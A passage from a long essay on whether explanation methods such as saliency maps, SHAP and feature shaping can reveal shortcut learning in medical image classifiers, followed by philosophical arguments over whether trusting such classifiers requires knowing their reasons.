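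In a second test, the team trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, and an analyst could have mistaken some of the other maps for legitimate explanations. The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a classifier or training data.

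*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will outline it. When the study used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

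Passing a weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence in an explanation method's favour. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to produce its own explanation maps, which changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. According to the paper, this suggests that the maps mark the regions the model uses. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps could still mark the wrong regions.

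### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert an engineer to a shortcut she did not know about. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background added to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. They also trained normal networks, for which the figure was below 10%.

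The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would mark only the tag. The table gives the similarity between this ideal map and the actual maps of tagged images. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, and anything above about 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hands: relies on tag / does not | Knees: relies on tag / does not | Dogs: relies on tag / does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
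| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dogs, the normal network's gradient maps were even slightly closer to the ideal. A mark on the tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses it, for instance by erasing the tag, but is not yet evidence that it does. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

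An engineer who does not suspect a tag may also examine only images without one, where the map has no tag to mark. On such images, the two kinds of network did produce different maps, which were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But an engineer usually has one network and no sound version to compare it with. Even if she had one, a difference between two maps of an untagged hand would not lead her to suspect a hospital tag.

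The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants who saw only the outputs of a classifier that relied on a cue gave it a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Among those who had not been warned, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which is neutral. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly the output depends on a feature that a person has named in advance.

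Part of the problem may lie in how people read explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's dependence on spurious cues, but people often cannot perceive it. A program might therefore detect a shortcut from maps that look normal to an engineer.

### What the theorems rule out

Some failures have a mathematical cause that better software cannot remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that give each input feature a score and satisfy two conditions. A method is complete if the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it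 would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, satisfy both conditions.

A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Let b be the brightness of a tag, between 0 and 1, and let the comparison inputs be spread evenly over that range. Completeness then fixes the score of b as f(b) minus the average of f. Consider two models at b = 0.5:

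| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score of b | Effect of a small change in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(b) = b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output changes by the same amount |
| f(b) = 1 if b > 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | None |

The tag's brightness gets a score of zero for the model that responds to it, and a positive score for the model that does not respond to it near its value in this image. The score depends on how the model behaves far from this image.

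Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any such method and any kind of model flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. Suppose an inspector uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Let sensitivity be the inspector's lowest success rate on any model that does respond, and specificity the lowest on any model that does not. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

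Somebody who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would do equally well, with 50% on each.

This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the scores fail on the classifiers people actually build. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few classifiers depend much on any one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model many times on altered inputs.

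Correlated features cause a separate problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. For example, if income and debt are closely correlated, some equally accurate credit models will rely more on income and others more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for some models and debt first for others, so it can change when the model is retrained. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

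Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging feature scores across many retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas a hospital uses one particular classifier, which may depend heavily on one of the tied features. A ranking computed for that classifier can be correct even if it is unstable, as long as somebody recomputes it after each retraining. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scoring features in groups can avoid this failure.

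### Cues planted in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays after adding one of three marks to a share of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting block across the bottom. The test images were marked in the same way and proportions. The AUC rose with the share of marked images and was almost perfect when every positive image had a mark, so ranking the networks by AUC alone would have favoured those that relied most on the marks.

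The researchers then took images for which adding the mark reversed the network's answer, and measured how much of the mark lay within the 10% of pixels each method scored highest. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, performed best. SHAP did extremely well on the tags but had difficulty with the bright lines. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag's position about equally whether or not the training data contained tags.

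SHAP did well in this test even though Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers it. The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues applied SHAP to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a whole tag can fit into one patch. They also chose images on which they knew the mark had changed the classifier's answer. Their results therefore show that some methods can locate a cue that matters, but not that anyone would have found it without knowing it was there.

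### A place is not a feature

Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. A map that highlights the lung is consistent with a network that detects the edge of a collapsed lung, the chest drain lying across it, or image texture that identifies the scanner. The photoacoustic networks could identify the machine from a tiny patch of tissue, so a map centred on the tissue would have looked reassuring even if the network was basing its diagnosis on the machine.

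Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing importance scores as a reduced form of an ideal explanation that would trace the whole causal chain from input to output. When the scores highlight the corner of an X-ray, the result is easy to interpret, because nothing there could be a sign of disease. Highlighting on the lung does little to distinguish a sound strategy from an unsound one, because either could produce it.

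### Models built to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. When a model is a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted measurements, the explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misdescribe the model. Researchers noticed the danger of the asthma rule, for example, only because one of their systems produced rules they could read.

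That system worked with facts such as whether a patient had asthma, which already mean something to a doctor. Individual pixels don't, so an interpretable image classifier has to construct meaningful features first. Attri-Net does this by generating a map for each disease, then applying a simple weighted sum to it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its AUC was similar to that of a standard network, and it was the only method that marked the bright vertical lines in a way people could understand. However, a neural network generates the maps, so people can follow the weighted sum but not how the maps were produced.

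A readable design can even create a shortcut. In a method called rationalization, one network selects part of the input and a second classifies the input using only that part, which then serves as the explanation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that this can add a spurious correlation even when the original data have none. For example, the first network might select a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one, and the second could learn to classify reviews by the punctuation alone. The explanation would correctly show that the classification depended on the comma, but the comma would not be a reason to think the review was negative.

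### Reading and reshaping internal features

Other methods look for meaningful features among the numbers a network computes internally, and some use those features to change the network's strategy. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this on the chest-drain problem. They trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays, half from patients with a collapsed lung and a drain and half from patients with neither. The drain predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting the drain or the disease.

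An existing network turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, z, and the classifier computed a weighted sum of them, w · z + b. The researchers estimated the direction v in which a drain moves z by subtracting the average for X-rays without a drain from the average for X-rays with one, keeping the rate of collapsed lungs equal in both groups. A drain then changes the classifier's score in proportion to w · v. In its simplest form, their method adds a penalty for this to the usual training error:

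training error + λ(w · v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w · v is zero, the network can still represent the drain, but moving z in the direction v has no effect on the score.

The method so far requires someone to suspect drains and label them, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for suspicious features. A separate program had broken the network's numbers down into 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. For each feature, they showed the language model five X-rays with the relevant areas highlighted and had it rate how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. Even when the instructions didn't mention drains, the language model picked them out, along with heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

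The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Most versions of the penalty based on labelled drains closed most of this gap, and several versions based on the language model's features matched or exceeded 56.0%.

This is an advance on the 2022 experiments because nobody had told the second version of the search what to look for. But the target was low. An accuracy of 56% is 14 out of 25 patients, little better than a coin toss, and with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 76%. Removing a bad cue does not by itself give the network a good one. The network's shortcut was also unusually conspicuous, and it predicted the label perfectly.

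Fel and colleagues' work on bird photographs shows why failing to find a cue inside a network is weak evidence that the cue is absent. To remove information about the background from one layer of a network, they applied a standard erasure technique and continued training. A simple detector refitted to that layer could then barely recognise the background, with an AUC of 0.59. But the network had kept the information in a form that the simple detector could not detect. A more flexible detector on the same layer still had an AUC above 0.98, and the simple kind worked again two layers later.

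### Cues that people cannot see

Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan or a chest X-ray in ways that doctors generally cannot, so nobody would spot such a cue on an explanation map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) locates the cue by comparing three networks: the classifier under examination, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. A program divides each network's maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance across the whole test set. It then removes from the classifier's and the sex predictor's rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the classifier favours the regions that reveal sex more than the balanced network does.

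The team tested this on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the most biased training set, only 50 of 10,000 X-rays went against the link between sex and disease. For one standard network design, the correlation was about 0.9 with that training set and fell towards zero as the team balanced the data.

A simple detector could recover the patient's sex from the network's internal numbers almost equally well after the most biased training (AUC 0.924) and after balanced training (AUC 0.909). Checking whether the network encoded sex would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether it used sex for the diagnosis.

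The method requires data on each patient's sex, and it would have to be repeated for age, scanner or any other suspected attribute. Its evidence is also correlational. Two networks can focus on the same region but use different features in it. The regions come from saliency maps, by default Grad-CAM, so the method also has the weaknesses of those maps.

### Reasons in words

A written explanation could avoid one weakness of maps, because it can state what the model found as well as where. A vision-language model might write that it diagnosed a collapsed lung from the visible edge of the lung, not from the drain. This explanation reveals the model's reasons only if the edge is visible in the image and the diagnosis depended on it.

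Either condition can fail. In medical tests by Gu and colleagues in 2025, models gave some correct answers while describing features in images they had never received. On the second condition, the 2026 *RFEval* tests found no clear relation between a model's accuracy and its faithfulness to the reasoning, so developers cannot assume that written reasons will become more faithful as models become more accurate.

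Erasing the feature that the explanation cites is a more direct check. If erasing the lung's edge changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis depended on the edge or on something erased with it. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation may be false, or the model may have had a second cue that was enough on its own, like the hypothetical network for which either the shape or the tag was enough.

Some researchers use a second model to describe a network's internal numbers in words. Fel and colleagues caution that the description can reflect what the second model has learned rather than information in the network. If the second model has learned what doctors look for, its description could give a doctor's reasons for a classification that the network based on something else.

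### Why a bad strategy is easier to expose

Researchers can show that a classifier relies on an unsound cue by altering that single cue and seeing the answers change. To show that it relies only on sound cues, they would have to rule out every other cue that could affect its answers, including ones that nobody has thought of or can see.

The difference can be large even for a good method. Suppose that half of all classifiers of some type rely on a shortcut. An inspection that combines maps with altered images finds the shortcut in 40% of those cases and never accuses a sound classifier. When it finds one, the matter is settled. When it finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut is still

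(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

down from 50%. If the inspection caught 90% of shortcuts, the figure would fall to about 9%. Researchers can measure that detection rate for cues they have planted themselves, such as tags and stripes. Nobody knows the rate for cues that no one has thought to plant, so a clean inspection of a diagnostic classifier cannot be turned into a definite probability that its reasoning is sound.

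## Whether trust requires knowing the reasons

If no inspection can establish that a classifier's reasoning is sound, it matters whether trust depends on sound reasoning. Premise 5 of the argument from a test score to trust requires both reliability and sound cues. Some philosophers think reliability is enough. Others think a classifier must also use sound cues, but that nobody has to be able to name them. The strictest view is that doctors or patients must know the classifier's reasons.

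### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London concludes that doctors should judge a classifier as they judge a drug, by testing how well it does one specific job.

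London also thinks a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Preferring understandable programs can also harm patients if those programs are less accurate. If an opaque classifier misses 5% of cancers and a readable one misses 7%, choosing the readable one means missing 200 more of every 10,000 cancers. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

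Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is hard to say what would satisfy a demand for interpretability. It also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness, which they may be able to get in other ways. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier serves women worse than men can compare its error rates for the two groups without knowing which features it uses.

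### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism offers a theory to support this attitude. In the version that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medicine. The definition they quote amounts to an inequality:

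P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was right by luck)

Durán and Formanek name four indicators that a program is reliable: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether a result is robust or an artefact of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement. A doctor can have all of this evidence without knowing how the program reached its answer.

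Computational reliabilism requires more than a high test score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with an AUC of 0.954. Durán denies that this score justifies believing that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and the network's categories have no connection to established research on either. His indicators of reliability therefore also include both fit with scientific knowledge and scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

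The first of these additions does not seem to fit the theory. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network kept sorting new faces correctly, it would be reliable in that sense even without a scientific basis. He doubts that it would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs, but his main complaint seems to be that the cues it uses, facial features, are the wrong kind of evidence.

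Durán and Jongsma's chief argument against relying on transparency is a regress. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to explain a classifier's diagnosis. If that program is opaque too, a doctor has no better reason to believe the map than to believe the diagnosis, and using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. This is a good reason not to take a map at face value, but it holds the explanation program to a stricter standard than the classifier. By reliabilist standards, the program needs only a good record, which researchers can establish by testing it on classifiers with planted cues.

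Durán and Jongsma count transparency among the indicators of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is difficult to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) presents their theory as an alternative to transparency, with an open-ended list of indicators that supports different degrees of trust.

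### Reliable over which cases?

A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and every patient belongs to many classes. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of all patients, 97% of women over 70, and 80% of patients X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. A woman of 75 who had a bedside X-ray belongs to all three groups, and the records may contain only six earlier patients like her. It is unclear which figure her doctor should use. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, and it is closely related to what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism.

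Knowing the classifier's strategy can show which class of cases matters. For example, if the machine's marker that the earlier rule read had nothing to do with age or sex, the rule would have caught about 98% of the first hospital's ill patients in every age group and in both sexes. But it would have caught all of the ill patients who had the marker and none of those who did not.

A reliabilist can reply that enough testing would reveal this without anyone looking inside the classifier. Sometimes it would, but testers can't try every way of dividing patients into groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups, most of which would be empty in any real test set. Testers have to choose a few groups to check, and even a rough idea of the classifier's strategy helps them choose well.

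Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had reportedly succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement.

A reliable classifier can also become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to predict serious cancers in patients from a district with a toxic factory. This helps while the factory is running, but five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone. The program still rates doubtful cases from the district as severe, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The error is difficult to spot afterwards because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks the same as one cured by surgery.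 Anyone who knew that the program used patients' addresses could have foreseen the problem when the factory closed.

### A stopped clock and a lucky classifier

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, holds that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He argues that a classifier can leave its users in a situation like that of someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and she formed it in a way that normally works, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because a minute later she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

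The clock fails what philosophers call the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Let w be the actual situation, d a measure of how much two situations differ, and ε the limit of what counts as a small difference. A classifier's output is then safe if it is true in

every situation w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the classifier gives the same output

The measure d cannot simply compare images, because moving a patient a few centimetres changes most of the pixels in an X-ray but is a small change in the world. If a COVID-19 classifier relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, even a correct report of the disease may be unsafe, because the classifier might have given the same answer for a healthy patient in the same position.

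Safety does not require a classifier to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The answer is therefore always right. An accurate explanation of the program could mark y as a factor, but y never changes the answer. An irrelevant cue in a classifier's strategy is thus a reason for further testing, which may show that the cue is harmless.

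Whether an output is safe also depends on where people use the classifier. Vandenburgh considers a classifier that recognises COVID-19 but mistakes the related disease SARS for it. If SARS accounts for 1 in 1,000 of its COVID-19 diagnoses at one hospital and 200 in 1,000 at another, then on his view even the 800 correct diagnoses at the second hospital are not knowledge, because each of those patients could easily have been a SARS patient. He compares this to Goldman's example of a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts.

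A reliabilist who measured each hospital separately would reach much the same verdict, since the diagnoses are 99.9% reliable at one and 80% at the other. The two views differ more when the nearby error has not yet happened anywhere. For example, two classifiers might have given the same answers for a hospital's last 10,000 patients, and 99% of those answers were correct. One classifier relies on lung tissue and the other on image noise, which predicts disease because the hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner. If the hospital replaces its scanners, only the first classifier will keep working.

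The day before the scanner was replaced, someone who counted only past successes would have to trust the two classifiers equally. Durán would not, because he defines reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and that range could include images from a new scanner. By that definition, the second classifier was never reliable, although nothing in its record showed this.

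Suppose the hospital is equally likely to have either of the two classifiers, and has a 10% chance of replacing its scanners this year. The chance that it gets new scanners and they break its classifier is then 5%. Testing the classifier on another 10,000 patients from the old scanners would not change that figure if both classifiers would give the same answers. A test on a few hundred labelled images from a new scanner would change it, even if nobody learned what the classifier relied on. The hospital needs evidence of which classifier it has, and finding out the classifier's strategy is only one way to get it.

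Vandenburgh's requirement seems too strong for many uses in medicine. In the earlier screening example, only 16% of the alarms were true, so a doctor could not know from an alarm that a patient was ill, but would still be right to order another test. Vandenburgh defines trust as accepting an output as sufficient for belief, with no further inquiry. It is more plausible to require knowledge for trust in this sense than for treating the output as one piece of evidence. Blackman draws a similar distinction in a review of the arguments over explanation in medicine, finding a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

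### What the drug analogy can support

Drugs differ from classifiers in ways that matter to London's argument. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works by the same mechanism year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, while people decide how algorithms work. Even if developers freeze a classifier, the scanners, software and patients that supply its images can still change. But a drug with fixed chemistry can also stop working, as an antibiotic can when bacteria become resistant to it.

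Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, defend the analogy by basing it instead on how researchers build up evidence about a drug, a process that London and Jonathan Kimmelman had analysed earlier. On that analysis, a molecule becomes a treatment only once trials have established the dose, the timing, the patients it suits and the outcomes to expect. Doctors can also learn from this information, which London and Kimmelman call an intervention ensemble, where the drug stops being useful.

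Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for classifiers. It would document three things:

- the conditions in which the classifier works, including its data, equipment and intended users
- its performance, including results for subgroups and the reasons for choosing each metric
- its function, including evidence that its outputs can serve the purpose people have in mind

A classifier that is reliable in its original setting may not be reliable in a new one. A well-documented ensemble helps a hospital judge this by letting it compare its own conditions with those in which the classifier worked. This is a better model than a simple comparison with aspirin, because a hospital with a new scanner would know to ask for new evidence.

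Ratti and Zuchowski go further and call transparency redundant, arguing that an ensemble can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. The asthma case gives them some support. A note that the recorded death rates reflected intensive care would have shown that the model was unfit for deciding whom to send home, regardless of how it worked internally. But someone has to think to write that note, and in the real case the researchers noticed the problem through a readable rule.

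One of their other examples counts against them. In 2020 researchers reported that they could detect cancer from microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy, using distinctive patterns they had found in 32 types of cancer. A reanalysis in 2023 invalidated the findings, showing that the researchers had mistaken human DNA for microbial DNA. Tumour DNA is so heavily mutated that some of it matches the standard human genome poorly, and databases of microbial genomes contain many mislabelled human sequences. Another warning sign was that many of the microbes the system identified had no known link to human disease, and some were species associated with extreme environments where no humans live. Only people who knew which microbes the system had picked out could notice this.

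Ratti and Zuchowski themselves list explanation tools as a way to catch shortcuts. Their examples suggest that an ensemble doesn't need a full account of the classifier's strategy, but that a partial one makes it more useful. Partial knowledge would also help people decide what to document. The photoacoustic networks described earlier could distinguish two machines of the same model, so requiring only that model of machine would have been too loose a condition.

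### A stricter standard for machines

Human experts are opaque too. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether the demand for transparent algorithms is a double standard, since people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterward. A radiologist who points to a shadow on the film may really have been swayed by knowing that the patient came from intensive care. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain.

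This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban opaque classifiers while accepting opaque experts. However, Hatherley and colleagues observe that it leaves open whether readable classifiers have advantages that justify preferring them. There are also reasons to treat people and programs differently. One radiologist's bad habit affects that radiologist's patients, but a classifier installed in 500 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them. People have much more experience of how doctors go wrong, for example through tiredness or haste, than of how networks do. Colleagues can also question a doctor and hold her accountable for what she tells them. Vandenburgh notes that a program cannot be accountable for its conclusions in this way.

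Holding classifiers to the same standard as doctors would require more than a high test score. Before they qualify, medical students must pass written exams and also work under supervision, where teachers can see how they handle unfamiliar patients.

### What patients are owed

Even a justified belief about a diagnosis does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When it predicts a raised risk, doctors who accept the prediction and put safety first can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

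Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, quotes a standard description of the doctor-patient relationship as a fiduciary one, in which the doctor undertakes to explain the treatment options and obtain informed consent. It does not follow that the doctor must explain how a classifier works. Durán and Jongsma think she has to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, and that the real threat to the patient's autonomy is a program that offers only one option.

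Véliz and colleagues reply that opacity can hide the choices that matter to a patient. For example, a program's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The doctor and patient cannot discuss that judgement if they cannot find it.

This problem is more serious for some programs than for others. With a diagnostic classifier, much of the value judgement lies in the alarm threshold. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, the threshold is about 1%. A patient who dreads unnecessary biopsies might consider a miss only 10 times as harmful, which raises the threshold to about 9%. If her probability of cancer is 5%, the two thresholds lead to opposite decisions. She can make her own choice if her doctor tells her the probability and the threshold, without either of them knowing which pixels the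 network used. A program that learned to recommend treatments by imitating past doctors is harder to deal with, because its recommendations may reflect those doctors' values even though nobody wrote them down.

There may also be a duty that doesn't depend on consequences. Vandenburgh thinks people can reasonably object when an algorithm makes decisions about them based on the wrong features. A patient might resent a diagnosis based on her postcode even if it was correct, so better accuracy would not answer the objection.

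### Disputes about facts and about values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. London assumes that readable models are less accurate. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth and maintains that simpler models can match neural networks, particularly on structured data with meaningful features. Researchers can settle this for each task by building both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

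Whether explanations help patients is also a factual question. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but more readable program could produce better results, because people tend to reject advice from algorithms they find opaque. A program that is right 95% of the time may do less good than one that is right 90% of the time if doctors ignore the first and use the second well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. But explanations might also persuade doctors to accept wrong answers. Only studies of doctors using such programs, including randomised trials, can show which effect is larger.

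No experiment can determine how much accuracy a patient should give up for an explanation. Surveys can record what people prefer, and Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. But a majority's preference does not remove any duty to give reasons to a patient who wants them. Whether trust requires knowledge is a separate question, because two people could agree on all the facts about a classifier and all the values at stake and still use the word "trust" differently.

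Driving also raises the question of values. A patient can ask about a threshold before agreeing to treatment, but a pedestrian never agrees to the threshold at which a passing car will brake. Any duty to give her the reasons for it therefore has to fall on the company and the regulator, either before the car goes on the road or after it has hit someone.

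## Tests that reveal the decision strategy before deployment

A company or hospital responsible for a classifier can learn a lot about its strategy without looking inside it, by changing its inputs and observing its answers, much as Pfungst put blinders on the horse Hans. Such behavioural tests are the most direct check on premise 4 of the argument from a test score to trust (that a classifier with a high score must be using sound cues). Some also bear on premise 2 (that the errors counted are the errors that matter) or premise 3 (that the conditions of use resemble the test). For most of these tests, the tester must first identify a particular cue that might be misleading the classifier. Some such cues can be found in the data before anyone has trained a classifier.

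### Auditing the data

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported on G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration. One example involves photographs from two skin clinics. One clinic mainly saw patients at high risk of cancer and often laid a ruler beside the lesion. The other was a general practice with a different camera. A network trained on photographs from both could learn that a ruler, or one camera's image quality, indicates cancer.

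Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool works. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, it computes two numbers. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute, A, reduces uncertainty about the label, Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. With two equally common labels, utility runs from 0, when the attribute says nothing about the label, to 1, when it settles the label. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. A likely shortcut scores high on both, because a classifier gains nothing from an attribute unrelated to the label and cannot use one that leaves no trace in the image.

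If most melanoma patients are old, a network could guess a patient's age by recognising the melanoma. Where the disease can reveal an attribute like this, the team trains separate age predictors on the malignant and the benign images, so that recognising the disease no longer helps them predict age.

They audited 25,331 photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
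|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The team had resized every photograph to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network was recovering the original height from other traces. Height and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic.

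Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. If a machine made 62.5% of the images of ill patients and 37.5% of those of healthy ones, its utility would be about 0.046, and the photoacoustic classifiers described earlier already showed bias at that imbalance. To express the risk as a change in AUC, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and trained classifiers on them. They then compared the AUC when the mark kept its link to the diagnosis with the AUC when it always pointed to the wrong one. For a mark as informative as the year or the image size, the two differed by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the link would not reverse so completely in a real clinic.

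An expert has to judge whether each attribute that the tool ranks highly is a flaw, because some, such as age, are medically relevant to skin cancer. The audit also describes only the data, and a classifier might ignore the year altogether. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts, so an audit can rank a cue even if nobody can see it. But it can rank only attributes that somebody recorded, and the seven above include neither ink nor rulers.

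### Hiding the relevant region

A masking test covers the part of the image that should decide the answer. With the lesion hidden, a skin-lesion classifier should do no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. On 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 roughly 95% of the time. An AUC of 0.70 would therefore be strong evidence against premise 4, because the classifier would be getting information about the diagnosis from somewhere other than the lesion.

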